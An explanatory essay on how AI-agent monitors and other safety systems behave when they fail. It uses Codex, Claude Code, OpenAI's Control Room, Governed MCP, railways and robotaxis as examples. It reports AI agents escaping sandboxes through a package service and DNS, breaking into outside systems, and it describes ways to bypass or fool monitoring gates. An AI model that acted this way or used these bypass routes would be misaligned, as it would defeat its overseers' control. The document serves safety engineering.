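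If the reviewer were down and Codex failed closed, 92.8% of these actions could still run. The outage would not make them less safe, because the reviewer never checks them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox without the reviewer detecting it.

Far fewer than 92.8% of tasks could finish, because one blocked download can hold up everything that depends on it. If the 720 actions were scattered at random, an agent would complete about 13 actions on average before needing approval, and only 22% of 20-action tasks would need no approval. But the actions probably come in clusters, such as when an agent installs several packages at the start of a job, so some tasks would stop almost immediately while others would finish as usual.

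Failing closed would hold up about 102 actions the reviewer would have approved for each one it would have refused. Failing open would let all 720 blocked actions run, including the seven the reviewer would have refused. The number of dangerous actions may differ from seven, because the reviewer may have refused some safe actions and approved some it should have refused. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped, for example by deleting data or weakening security.

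Codex could instead send the 720 actions to the user. Auto-review had reduced the user's interruptions from 720 to 3, and an outage would reverse that. A user who had planned to leave the agent working alone would have to supervise it closely or let it wait.

The same figures suggest that Codex's limits on repeated refusals seldom interrupt ordinary work. The reviewer refused about 1% of the requests it reviewed, whereas the limit of ten refusals in fifty reviews is a rate of 20%. An agent that reaches this limit has probably run into an unusual problem.

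OpenAI cautions that the proportions vary with the task and the sandbox settings. They would also differ for Claude Code, whose sandbox is optional. Without it, Claude Code sends its classifier many shell commands that Codex would run in its sandbox without review. The same outage would therefore probably stop a larger share of Claude Code's work than of Codex's.

### A gateway that cannot read its spending records

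A company can also connect its staff to Claude through a Claude apps gateway, which can limit how much each person spends. If the gateway cannot read its spending records, it blocks the request as a precaution, and the user sees the message "spend limit unavailable". Anthropic says the fault usually clears by itself.

This check protects a budget, but its designers also had to decide what the system should do when information is missing. Blocking has a wider effect here than in Claude Code's auto mode because the gateway stops the request to the model. Without the model, the agent can't decide what to do next, even if the next step would only have been to read a file.

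The table compares the fallbacks at the dates given above.

| Product and failure | What is blocked | What continues | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's content filter: down or too slow | Nothing | The request completes unfiltered | The customer's software, through an error field |
| Claude Code: its own classifier is unavailable or its reply is unreadable | The action | Reads, most edits in the working folder, and commands that narrow rules allow | The agent by message; an interactive user by a dim "Not run" line |
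| Claude Code: conversation too long for its own classifier | The action, unless a user approves it | The same exempt work | The user by a prompt, if present |
| Claude Code: no verdict from the server | The action, and the whole turn after ten responses in a row | The same exempt work until the turn stops | The agent by message; the user by a warning, or an error in an unattended run |
| Claude Code: no final review of a subagent | Nothing | The main agent receives the report | The main agent, by a note or warning |
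| Codex: reviewer times out or fails | The action that needed approval | Work inside the sandbox | The agent, which learns that a timeout does not prove danger |
| Claude apps gateway: spending records unreadable | The request to the model | Nothing that needs a new reply from the model | The user, by an error message |

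## Can an AI monitor be built so that its failure is noticed?

Engineers can build a monitor so that a crash, a timeout or a garbled reply stops the action it was checking, and this takes only a few lines of code. A monitor that is still running but giving wrong answers is much harder to notice.

A semaphore arm's weight pulls it to stop even in a failure the designer overlooked, but software has no similar force pulling it towards a safe state. When a check crashes, the computer does whatever the surrounding program specifies next, and the programmer may have written that part without considering crashes. If the next step is to run the agent's command, the command will run without having passed the check.

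### A gate that needs the word "allow"

The gate below gives a coding agent's monitor five seconds to return a verdict on a command.

```
function may_run(command):
    verdict = "none"
    try:
        verdict = monitor.check(command, time_limit = 5 seconds)
    on error or timeout:
        report_fault(command)
    return verdict == "allow"
```

The last line lets the command run only if the verdict is exactly "allow". If the monitor crashes or runs out of time, the verdict is still "none" and the gate refuses. Now suppose the programmer had written the last line differently, using the symbol for "is not equal to":

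```
    return verdict != "block"
```

| Monitor's reply | Gate that requires "allow" | Gate that only looks for "block" |
|---|---|---|
| "allow" | Command runs | Command runs |
| "block" | Command refused | Command refused |
| None, because the monitor crashed | Command refused | Command runs |
| None within five seconds | Command refused | Command runs |
| Unreadable text | Command refused | Command runs |

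The two versions behave identically while the monitor works, so ordinary testing will not reveal the mistake. Somebody has to switch the monitor off on purpose and see what happens. The second version relies on exclusion, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned against, and its author forgot to exclude the case where the verdict is missing.

Even the correct version depends on the code around it. If report_fault fails, perhaps because the disk is full, the error passes to the code that called the gate, which may be written to ignore errors and continue. If a verdict arrives after the agent has moved on to the next command, the gate could also apply it to the wrong command, unless each verdict identifies the command it covers.

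### Putting the gate on the only path

A gate is no use if the agent can go around it. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gate for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. Many existing checks are libraries, packages of code that the agent's own program loads. Son lists ways the program can bypass such a check even if the library has no bugs. The program can skip loading the library, replace its checking function with one that does nothing, or change a refusal into a permission before anything acts on it.

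Son therefore put the gate in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the agent's code cannot alter it. In an earlier version of the paper, Son claimed that the gate covered all 123 paths from the agent to the system. Son later rebuilt the test and found 59 paths, of which 43 went through the gate. Ten of the others did nothing that needed checking. The remaining six were system calls, requests that ordinary programs make to the kernel, that could reach data or messages without a verdict. Son withdrew the original claim and listed the six gaps.

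Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, prove that no request can bypass their gate for robots, but the proof assumes that the gate is the only way to reach the robot's controls. They also found no bypass in 240,000 decision logs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a log kept by the gate would not necessarily contain an action that went around it.

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered an unplanned path to the internet during an internal test of its models' hacking ability. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that the path ran through an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other left messages on the service and used it to reach the internet. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The package service became unstable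 and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began handling the matter as a security incident the next day.

Designers can make a bypass less useful by giving the gate something the action needs. If only the gate holds the password to a company's server, an agent that bypasses the gate can reach the server but cannot log in. A crashed gate cannot supply the password, so the server refuses the agent even if no program has detected the crash. This is perhaps the closest software comes to a falling signal arm.

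### Permissions that expire

A running job can be given permissions that expire, so that it has to keep obtaining new ones and stops when it can't get one. The more obvious way to halt a job is to send it a stop command, but the command may get lost or the job may not act on it.

OpenAI uses a fail-safe default to control the models in its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitor that finds a problem can send the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the server running the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. The server also rejects requests if Control Room has failed, been switched off or been tampered with.

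The server makes this check, so a halt works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. Services for customers have separate arrangements.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers store recent permissions instead of asking for a new one each time. A job can continue on a stored permission for a while, much as a German ETCS train can run for 40 seconds after its last message from the control centre. An agent that issues a command every two seconds could issue about 17 more in that time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. A shorter delay would stop a dangerous job sooner, but a briefer fault in Control Room would then presumably interrupt every job.

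Stopping the model's output does not by itself end a program the agent has already started. If the agent has launched a script that deletes files one by one, a complete halt has to stop the script too.

### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

Some monitors observe an agent while it works and raise an alarm only when something is wrong, instead of returning a verdict on each command. If such a monitor fails, it can be mistaken for a working one that has found nothing wrong, as with Post's radiation detector.

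The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a regular message showing that the monitor is still running. A watchdog timer counts down and restarts at each heartbeat. If the timer reaches zero, it stops the agent or puts it into a reduced mode. With a heartbeat every second and a three-second timer, one lost message does not trigger a response, and if the monitor fails, the agent runs unmonitored for at most three seconds before the timer acts.

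A heartbeat shows only that the code that sends it is working. If that code runs separately from the code that checks the agent, heartbeats can continue after the checking has stopped. It is safer to send each heartbeat only after the monitor has completed a check. The watchdog should also run on separate equipment, since a crash of the whole computer would otherwise disable both the monitor and its watchdog.

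Experiments by Qin and colleagues suggest what an unnoticed loss might look like. Their system checks a robot's actions before they start, and a separate watcher observes the robot as it carries them out. When they removed the watcher, the first check still stopped 97.2% of unauthorized actions, and the robot still recovered from about 90% of the failures they introduced. But the system detected none of the violations that arose during an action, and every unsafe run continued. An operator who looked only at the blocking and recovery rates would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

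The design halts all actions if the whole supervising layer crashes or stops responding. Qin and colleagues did not test this, and they leave watchdogs for the layer itself to future work.

### Violations that a working watcher missed

With the monitor running, the system still missed 38.7% of the violations that arose during an action and detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close to the robot. These figures are less alarming than they sound because they come from a simulation in which the researchers chose how well the monitor worked.

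One study ran 1,000 randomised trials with a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. In half of the trials, the robot attempted something unauthorized, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the other half, it began a permitted action and then met one of six problems, including excessive force, excessive speed and a person nearby. Each trial used one of four settings, meant for different environments, and the monitor's chance of detecting a violation was set at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the setting. The measured detection rate was 61.3%, close to the roughly 60% expected from the average of those values. The result therefore gives little idea of how often a monitor with real cameras and sensors would miss a violation.

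The 24.8% detection rate measured for people has a similar explanation. The watcher looked for people only in the setting for spaces they share with robots, where it had a 0.9 chance of detecting them. If a quarter of the trials used this setting, the expected rate over all trials is 22.5%, close to the measured rate, so the watcher probably detected about nine in ten people in shared spaces.

The more realistic danger is that somebody chooses the wrong setting. If a visitor walks into a laboratory where the robot is in testing mode, the monitor still checks force and speed but does not respond to the visitor. Every component is working as designed, and no crash or timeout occurs.

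Failing closed did nothing about any of these misses, because the supervising layer was still running and had found nothing wrong.

Making the watcher more sensitive helped. At the highest sensitivity, it detected 96.4% of violations, and no unsafe run continued. Qin and colleagues chose lower values for some settings because they expected a sensitive watcher to raise more false alarms, but they did not count false alarms when they compared sensitivities.

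Repeated checks can also help if the misses are independent. A watcher with a 30% chance of detecting a violation at each look has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of detecting it within five looks. In the simulation, Qin and colleagues attribute a gain of only 1.3 percentage points to repeated looks. Real misses often have a lasting cause, such as a person standing in a camera's blind spot, and the next look will probably miss that person too.

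### A dead model and a confidently wrong one

Son treats these two failures separately. The main check in Governed MCP is a language model that reads a proposed tool call and compares its probabilities of answering "Safe" and "Dangerous". If the model is not loaded, has run out of working memory or is stuck, the gate blocks every tool call until the model recovers. The gate also will not start with a model whose vocabulary does not suit this kind of question.

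None of this helps if the model returns a well-formed but wrong probability, which Son calls "garbage-but-confident" output. Son uses two other defences against this. When the system starts, it measures the model's bias on seven blank prompts and corrects for it. After the model's check, a separate layer applies twelve fixed rules, one of which can forbid commands that touch a password file.

Both defences are limited. The bias is measured only once, so the measurement would not reveal a fault that develops later. Son's tests suggest that the fixed rules alone would miss most dangerous calls. Son wrote and labelled 101 tool calls, 37 of them dangerous. The complete system blocked 30 of the dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. With the model's check removed, the remaining layers blocked only 10 of the dangerous calls.

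The gate would stop all 37 dangerous calls if the model were dead, 30 if it were working normally, and about 10 if it confidently answered "Safe" to everything. With the model dead, the gate would also stop all 64 harmless calls, so somebody would soon notice. If the model always answered "Safe", users would see fewer refusals than usual and might take this for an improvement.

In an earlier run, one of the commands the model missed hid every file in a website's folder by renaming them. The model gave it a score equivalent to about a 21% chance of danger, probably because renaming files is usually harmless. Smaller errors can also matter, because the gate refuses a call only if the model is more than 90% confident that it is dangerous. Between 70% and 90%, the system records a warning but normally lets the call go ahead, so a modest loss of confidence can let through a call that would otherwise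 have been refused.

The log may also be incomplete. In Son's published pseudocode, a refusal caused by an unavailable model is the only kind that leaves no audit record, although the text describes a record for every decision. If the real program works the same way, users would notice that nothing runs but could not learn why from the audit log.

### Second monitors and known answers

A second monitor can catch the first one's wrong answers if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of dangerous actions and both must allow an action before it runs. If their misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous actions get through. If the second also misses half of the actions that the first misses, 5% get through. Requiring two approvals also increases false refusals. If each monitor wrongly refuses 2% of harmless actions, and these errors are independent, the two together refuse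 nearly 4%.

A second check adds little if it repeats similar rules. Qin and colleagues tested a two-stage guard whose second stage repeated the first check with force and speed limits 10 to 15% tighter. It stopped 96.2% of unauthorized actions, the same as a single stage. The actions it was meant to stop involved missing permissions, forbidden zones and restricted objects, and a lower speed limit does not stop those.

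Son's layers differ much more, since one is a language model and another searches the text for known patterns of attack. Yet removing the text search increased the number of dangerous calls blocked from 30 to 31. To help block dangerous calls, a second monitor has to be good at something the first is bad at, and being different does not guarantee that. Even a mediocre second monitor may be useful for noticing failures, because a sudden rise in disagreements suggests that one of the two monitors has changed.

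An operator can also send a monitor commands whose correct verdict is known, without running them. Son's test program included one such dangerous call, and the gate refused it. One dangerous test command is enough to expose a monitor that has started to allow everything, but a gradual decline is harder to detect. Son's gate missed 7 of 37 dangerous calls (about 19%), so 20 dangerous test commands would produce about four misses on average. If the true miss rate rose to 30%, the average would be six, a difference that chance could easily produce.

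The tests must also resemble real work and change over time, or the monitor may keep passing them while failing on new commands. The time between tests limits how long a detectable fault can stay hidden, as with the German rule for duplicated relays.

OpenAI tests its containment similarly, except that the correct result is always that nothing gets out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a combination of model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 reports that training now runs without internet access, inside a sandbox, a virtual machine (a simulated computer that separates the job from the real one) and a network boundary. Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to get through these barriers.

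OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that those attempts found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Such tests are better than a checklist because they can reveal paths that nobody had thought to list. But a failed attempt is evidence only about the models that made it, and the next model trained inside the barriers may be more capable.

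### Handing control to a simpler controller

For a robot, refusing the next command may not be enough, because the machine is already moving. The Simplex architecture is a form of runtime assurance. A complicated controller, perhaps a learned one, normally drives the machine, and a checker hands control to a simpler, better-tested controller while there is still time for it to keep the machine safe. Qin and colleagues credit Simplex with pioneering this arrangement.

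A warehouse robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second, whose simple controller can brake at 1 metre per second squared, needs up to v²/2a, or 2 metres, to stop. If the checker measures the distance to the nearest obstacle every tenth of a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between measurements. The checker's threshold for handing over to the simple controller should therefore be at least 2.2 metres.

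If the checker crashes in the basic design, nothing hands over control and the learned controller keeps driving. A designer can prevent this by making the simple controller the default and letting the learned one drive only while the checker keeps renewing its permission. If each permission lasts half a second, the robot may travel 1 metre after the checker crashes and then needs 2 metres to stop. The checker must therefore hand over control 3 metres from an obstacle instead of 2.2, so the robot will brake for more obstacles that it could have avoided.

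A checker that is wrong is more dangerous than one that stops working. If its sensor reports 10 metres when the obstacle is 2 metres away, the checker will keep renewing the permission and the simple controller will never take over. Even if the simple controller did take over, it might not help, because it may use the same sensor. A separate bumper switch that cuts the motor would provide some protection, but only after contact.

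The arrangement suits robots because a checker can compare a few measured quantities, such as speed and distance, with a limit that engineers set in advance. A coding agent's checker has no such limit for determining whether a user wanted a branch deleted. It has to interpret the user's intentions, which is about as complicated as the agent's own task. The simple controller could still be useful as a fixed program that saves the work and switches the agent to read-only access, but a fallible classifier would have to trigger the handover.

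### From an alert to a halt

A problem can continue long after a monitor detects it. On 20 September 2026, a research agent at OpenAI was working on a training task that involved searching for information when it found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it 3 minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. A mechanism that takes 35 seconds to carry out a decision would have saved little of that time.

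A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that a job would stop if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert was a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In effect, this rule makes human review fail closed. It is unclear whether the rule already applied to the September job, which ran for much longer than 30 minutes after the alert.

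After that incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the path in two independent layers. If monitoring now detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job without waiting for them. An automatic halt makes sense because a model in an offline environment has no legitimate reason to be online, so most of these alerts should point to a real problem. An automatic halt would be harder to justify for alerts about suspicious reasoning, which may often turn out to be innocent. If such alerts kept stopping useful work, staff would have the same motive to disable the halt as the crew of Tangmere had to isolate their warning system.

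## When is stopping itself dangerous?

A standing train is usually safe because the signals behind it keep other trains away. That protection failed at Clapham Junction and near Fort Totten. Even when the signals work, the people on board may not be safe where the train stops, for example if it is on fire in a tunnel.

### A burning train in the Channel Tunnel

The Channel Tunnel's planners wanted burning passenger trains to keep moving. According to RAIB's *Fire on HGV shuttle in the Channel Tunnel* (2007), the specification required these trains to be able to leave the tunnel with a fire on board. Each had two locomotives, either of which could haul the whole train, and the design had to keep a fire from spreading to the next wagon for 30 minutes, about the time a train takes to travel the tunnel's 50 kilometres at 100 km/h.

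Freight shuttles carry lorries, with the drivers in a separate coach behind the front locomotive. The first design enclosed the lorries in fire-resistant wagons, but the weight of these wagons would have limited the shuttles to lorries of about 35 tonnes, when the European limit was 44. The tunnel's operator, Eurotunnel, switched to wagons with open ends and perforated sides, which could not contain a fire. It still planned to drive a burning freight shuttle out of the tunnel, a policy known as "drive-through".

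On 18 November 1996, security guards saw a fire on a freight shuttle as it entered the Channel Tunnel from France at 21:48. The control centre told the driver to continue to an emergency siding in England. Some minutes later, a warning lamp in the cab lit, indicating a fault that might derail the train. The driver stopped at 21:58, according to a timeline in Commercial Motor. The shuttle was about 19 kilometres into the tunnel.

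Thick smoke then hid the door to the service tunnel, which runs between the two railway tunnels and serves as a refuge. Controllers tried to blow the smoke away at 22:13 but had set the fan blades wrongly. They corrected this at 22:20, and the crew could then find the door and lead the passengers out. All 34 people on board survived.

The official inquiry, by the Channel Tunnel Safety Authority, recommended abandoning drive-through. It told Eurotunnel to allow for the failure of a locomotive, a brake line or the overhead power supply, among other things. A train needs all of these to drive out, and a fire can damage any of them, so driving out can't be a fail-safe default in the way that a falling signal arm is. Eurotunnel needed a good plan for stopping even if it intended trains to keep going. But The Independent reported that the inquiry found staff had "forgotten" some emergency instructions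 and applied others too late or in the wrong order.

Eurotunnel then adopted different rules for different trains, which the French and British accident investigators described in a joint report (BEA-TT and RAIB, 2010). After a confirmed fire alarm, a freight shuttle must stop so that people can escape into the service tunnel, unless its front locomotive has already passed the last ventilation shaft. That shaft is 6.4 kilometres from the French exit and 9.95 kilometres from the British one, so at 100 km/h the shuttle has about four to six minutes left in the tunnel. All other trains continue to the emergency siding.

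Passenger trains have better protection against fire than freight shuttles but are harder to evacuate. *Developing New Evacuation Procedures for the Channel Tunnel* (Demetriou, 2017) describes the earlier plan for a passenger train that had to make an uncontrolled stop with a fire somewhere in the middle. Controllers would blow fresh air towards the longer part of the train while the passengers there got out, then reverse the fans and evacuate the rest. Exercises showed that this could take too long.

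The new rule for freight shuttles worked in August 2006, when a lorry caught fire on its way to France. The crew evacuated everyone to the service tunnel within ten minutes of stopping, and nobody was injured. But the driver could not stop just anywhere, because the shuttle was approaching a "go zone", a stretch of tunnel around a track crossover where drivers must not stop. No signs marked where the zone began or ended. The driver also failed to report the fire alarm in his cab. RAIB estimated that the shuttle might have stopped up to six minutes earlier if he had reported it promptly.

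Stopping is also dangerous, because it leaves a burning train in the tunnel. The railway journalist Richard Hope put the insurers' bill for damage and lost revenue in 1996 at more than £60 million, and warned that a fire would probably have spread to several lorries before firefighters could reach it. Eurotunnel later built SAFE stations, where a driver can stop the train and water-mist equipment can keep the fire in check.

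Another fire, in January 2015, led to another use for these stations. *Fire on board a freight shuttle in the Channel Tunnel* (2016) describes how a shuttle with open-topped wagons lost its overhead power while entering the tunnel, stopped, and set off again three minutes later. About 20 minutes after that, equipment detected a fire on board. An open-topped shuttle that cuts off the power at the entrance must now stop at the first SAFE station for checks.

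### Letting the driver delay a stop

A passenger who sees smoke can also stop a train in a bad place. On many older trains, pulling the emergency handle applied the brakes wherever the train was. European technical rules for new trains now give the driver about ten seconds to acknowledge the alarm before the brakes come on automatically. A driver who acknowledges it can keep the train moving until it has left a tunnel or reached a station.

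Stopping is still the default, since the train brakes if the driver does nothing, perhaps because of illness. The override only lets someone with a better view of the situation choose where the train stops.

The rules for passenger alarms are stricter at platforms than in tunnels because the likely danger is different. If a passenger operates the alarm while the train is leaving a station, the brakes come on at once, and the driver cannot release them until the train has stopped. A closing door may have trapped somebody's arm or coat, in which case every extra metre could injure or kill them.

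### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

Driverless taxis face this choice more often than trains do, and no signalling system protects them when they stop. On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account of that day, explains why some of its taxis stood still and added to the traffic jams.

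Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as California law requires of human drivers. Each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. The rule resembles the "stop and proceed" signal on American railways. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the default itself seems to have worked most of the time.

A Waymo car that was unsure about a junction could ask a staff member to confirm its choice. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for an answer in junctions or traffic lanes.

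An increase in requests for help can cause a long queue. If the 7,000 crossings took six hours, the cars reached about 20 dark signals a minute. Suppose they requested help at one in ten, and staff could answer three requests a minute. Two requests would arrive each minute, and few cars would wait long. If the cars requested help at one in four instead, five requests would arrive each minute and the queue would grow by two. After an hour, 120 cars would be waiting, and the last would wait 40 minutes for an answer. A real queue would grow more slowly because waiting cars don't approach other junctions, though they may block cars that are doing so.

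Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Smith suspected that poor handling of the queue could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He added that a blackout could disable the wireless network, and the cars could then get no help.

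The cars failed closed: when a request went unanswered, they had no verdict, so they waited. Waiting does little harm when a coding agent holds back a delete command, because the files stay as they were. But a car waiting in a junction blocks buses and fire engines, and may block another car that staff are trying to free.

Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in groups. It also began updating the cars' software with information about power cuts, so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests in the next blackout, but it removes some human checks when the streets are unusually chaotic. Waymo's cars have driven through more than 7,000 dark junctions, which is some evidence that they can manage without those checks.

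The update helps less in other emergencies. A flood or an earthquake could cause a different burst of requests, and Waymo's list of fixes does not include a limit on how long a car may wait for an answer. ETCS has such a limit for radio contact. A robotaxi could likewise wait, say, 20 seconds, then clear the junction and park at the next safe place. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the blackout that regulators should require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the state's robotaxi services, said it was looking into the stoppages.

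Smith is partly concerned with what counts as a safe state. The car industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that an automated car should reach when it cannot continue. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for this condition. A car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, should arguably no longer be classified as "level 4", the level at which a car needs no human to make it safe. This seems right. A standard that accepts any stationary car as safe makes the same assumption as the railway, but roads lack the signals that keep other trains away from a stopped train.

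### Cars that stopped in Wuhan and one that moved in San Francisco

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and sent out officers along with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said the failure affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

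The Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan stopped in traffic without pulling over. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) described some standing in the middle lanes of ring roads with their hazard lights flashing and traffic passing on both sides. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentioned online videos of other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind, and passengers who waited for hours.

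A robotaxi stopped in a fast lane depends on every approaching driver to notice it in time. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 74 metres to stop. A driver following a lorry may not see the robotaxi until the lorry changes lanes, and by then it could be much closer than 74 metres.

Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure", which could mean several things. A car whose driving computer has crashed may only be able to brake. If it has only lost contact with a central server, it could still use its own cameras and steering to pull over. A carmaker can prepare for a computer failure by adding a simpler backup that can steer the car out of traffic, and for a lost connection by storing on board what the car needs to pull over.

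Pulling over can be more dangerous than staying put. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. It dragged her about six metres, reaching about 12 km/h, before it stopped again.

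Later that month California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The Cruise car would have done less harm by staying still, but the Waymo cars needed to leave the junctions. A workable rule could copy the one for passenger alarms. After any contact with a person, or an impact the software cannot explain, the car would stay still until a human had checked around and beneath it. In other failures, it would leave the traffic lane if it could. The car might still misclassify what had happened, as Cruise's did, so the rule should require a strong reason to move after a collision.

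### Halting halfway through a database migration

Stopping can also leave software in a dangerous state. A database migration, which changes how a company stores its data, often has many steps. If an agent's monitor crashes partway through, failing closed prevents the next step but leaves the completed steps in place.

Suppose an online shop is converting a million stored prices from dollars to cents. A coding agent multiplies the prices by 100 in batches of 10,000, and its monitor checks the command for each batch. The monitor crashes after batch 60, so the agent cannot run batch 61. The database now holds 600,000 prices in cents and 400,000 in dollars.

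If the shop's website still reads every price as dollars, a $20 lamp from a converted batch will sell for $2,000. If the website has already switched to cents, a $20 lamp from an unconverted batch will sell for 20 cents, and customers may buy many before anyone notices. The agent has three ways to respond.

| Response | Prices afterwards | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 600,000 in cents, 400,000 in dollars | The shop sells at wrong prices until a person repairs the data |
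| Roll back | All in dollars | The agent runs 60 commands unchecked and may reverse a batch that it never converted |
| Finish | All in cents | The agent runs 40 commands unchecked and spreads any mistake to the remaining prices |

Rolling back requires more unchecked commands than finishing does, even though it looks more cautious. It also needs a reliable record of the completed batches, because a stored price of 2,000 could mean $20 after conversion or $2,000 before it. If the crash interrupted the record of batch 60, the agent has to guess whether that batch was converted.

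Finishing the migration is reasonable if the agent's method for converting prices is correct and the monitor's crash had nothing to do with the agent. It is a poor choice if somebody disabled the monitor on purpose, or if the agent has been converting prices wrongly since the first batch. Stopping is best if the shop is closed during the migration, since nobody can buy anything at a wrong price, but the shop loses sales until it reopens.

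The programmers can avoid most of this dilemma before the migration starts. Many databases support transactions, which keep a group of changes provisional until a final command, called a commit, makes them permanent. If the agent makes all 100 changes in one transaction and its connection closes before the commit, the database automatically discards them. But a long transaction can delay other work on the same data, and discarding the changes can't undo emails the agent has already sent to customers.

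For a large table, the agent could instead write the new prices into a separate column while the website keeps reading the old one. It can then stop after any batch without affecting the shop. Once a person or a working monitor has checked the new column, a single change switches the website to it. Until then, the programmers must make sure that any change to an old price also reaches the new column.

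If neither method is practical, the monitor can review a fixed rollback script before the first batch runs. A rule can then allow only that script to run while the monitor is down. Without such a rule, a gate that fails closed would block the rollback too.

### A distillation column and its AI supervisor

Chemical plants run continuously, and shutting one down takes several careful steps. Engineers therefore often separate the equipment that keeps a plant steady from whatever sets its targets, so that the plant can keep running if the targets stop changing. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested this arrangement with a language model on a simulated distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a mixture by boiling it.

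Every five minutes the model proposed purity targets for the products at the top and bottom of the column. Conventional controllers, not the model, adjusted the flows to meet those targets. If the model failed in a real plant built this way, the controllers could keep using the last targets they had received.

The study did not test that handover. If a call to the model timed out or returned an error, the program ended the control loop without retrying or switching to another model. This made the results easier to trust, because no substitute model could contribute to them unnoticed. But the study does not show how the column would have behaved if the model had become unavailable halfway through a run.

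Rosenthal tested what happens when a safety check rejects the model's targets. The check copies the state of the simulated plant, runs the copy 30 minutes into the future with the proposed targets, and looks for violations of nine limits. If it finds one, the plant gets the last targets that passed.

In one test the flow into the column rose by 20%. Without the check, the model moved its targets away from the required purity to follow the disturbed plant in six of ten runs. With the check, the median accumulated error (the distance from the required purity, added up over time) fell from 6.40 to 0.49, but the column did not return to the required purity within the hour. The check had accepted the model's first few wrong targets because each looked safe, so the last accepted target was already wrong. Holding the last accepted value limits the damage from a slow drift, but it also preserves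 any drift that occurred before the hold.

If the check rejected the first proposal of a run, it had no fallback and the run ended. This happened 51 times. In 50 of these cases, the model had proposed exactly the purity the plant was supposed to achieve, 99%. The check rejected this correct target because 99% was also the upper safety limit, and at one operating condition the column normally overshot it by about 0.05 percentage points while settling. Rosenthal prefers to fix this by setting the plant's targets slightly inside its safety limits.

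During steady operation with disturbances, losing the AI model would probably do little harm, and might even help, if the controllers went back to targeting the required purity instead of keeping the model's last target. Under these conditions, the model did much worse than a conventional controller holding fixed targets. At the 95th percentile of runs, the accumulated error was 3.90 with the model and 0.38 without it.

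The model was better at bringing the column to its target from an unusual starting state, with a corresponding error of 58.55, compared with 162.08 without the model. If it failed during such a move, the controllers could keep holding a target intended to last only five minutes. Operators would then need either a safe intermediate target they had chosen beforehand or a person who could take over the move.

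## What does failing closed cost when many systems share one monitor?

A company may run thousands of AI agents that all send their commands to the same monitor. If the monitor fails closed, one fault in it can stop every agent at once, including those doing harmless work.

Even a reliable monitor will interrupt long jobs fairly often. Suppose 0.1% of reviews time out and a job needs 720 of them, the number OpenAI counted in 10,000 Codex actions. The chance that every review returns a verdict is 0.999^720, or about 49%, so the job has a 51% chance of at least one timeout. If the agent's software retries each failed request once, and the two attempts are independent, both time out in only one review in a million. The job's chance of being interrupted then falls to 0.07%, or about one in 1,400.

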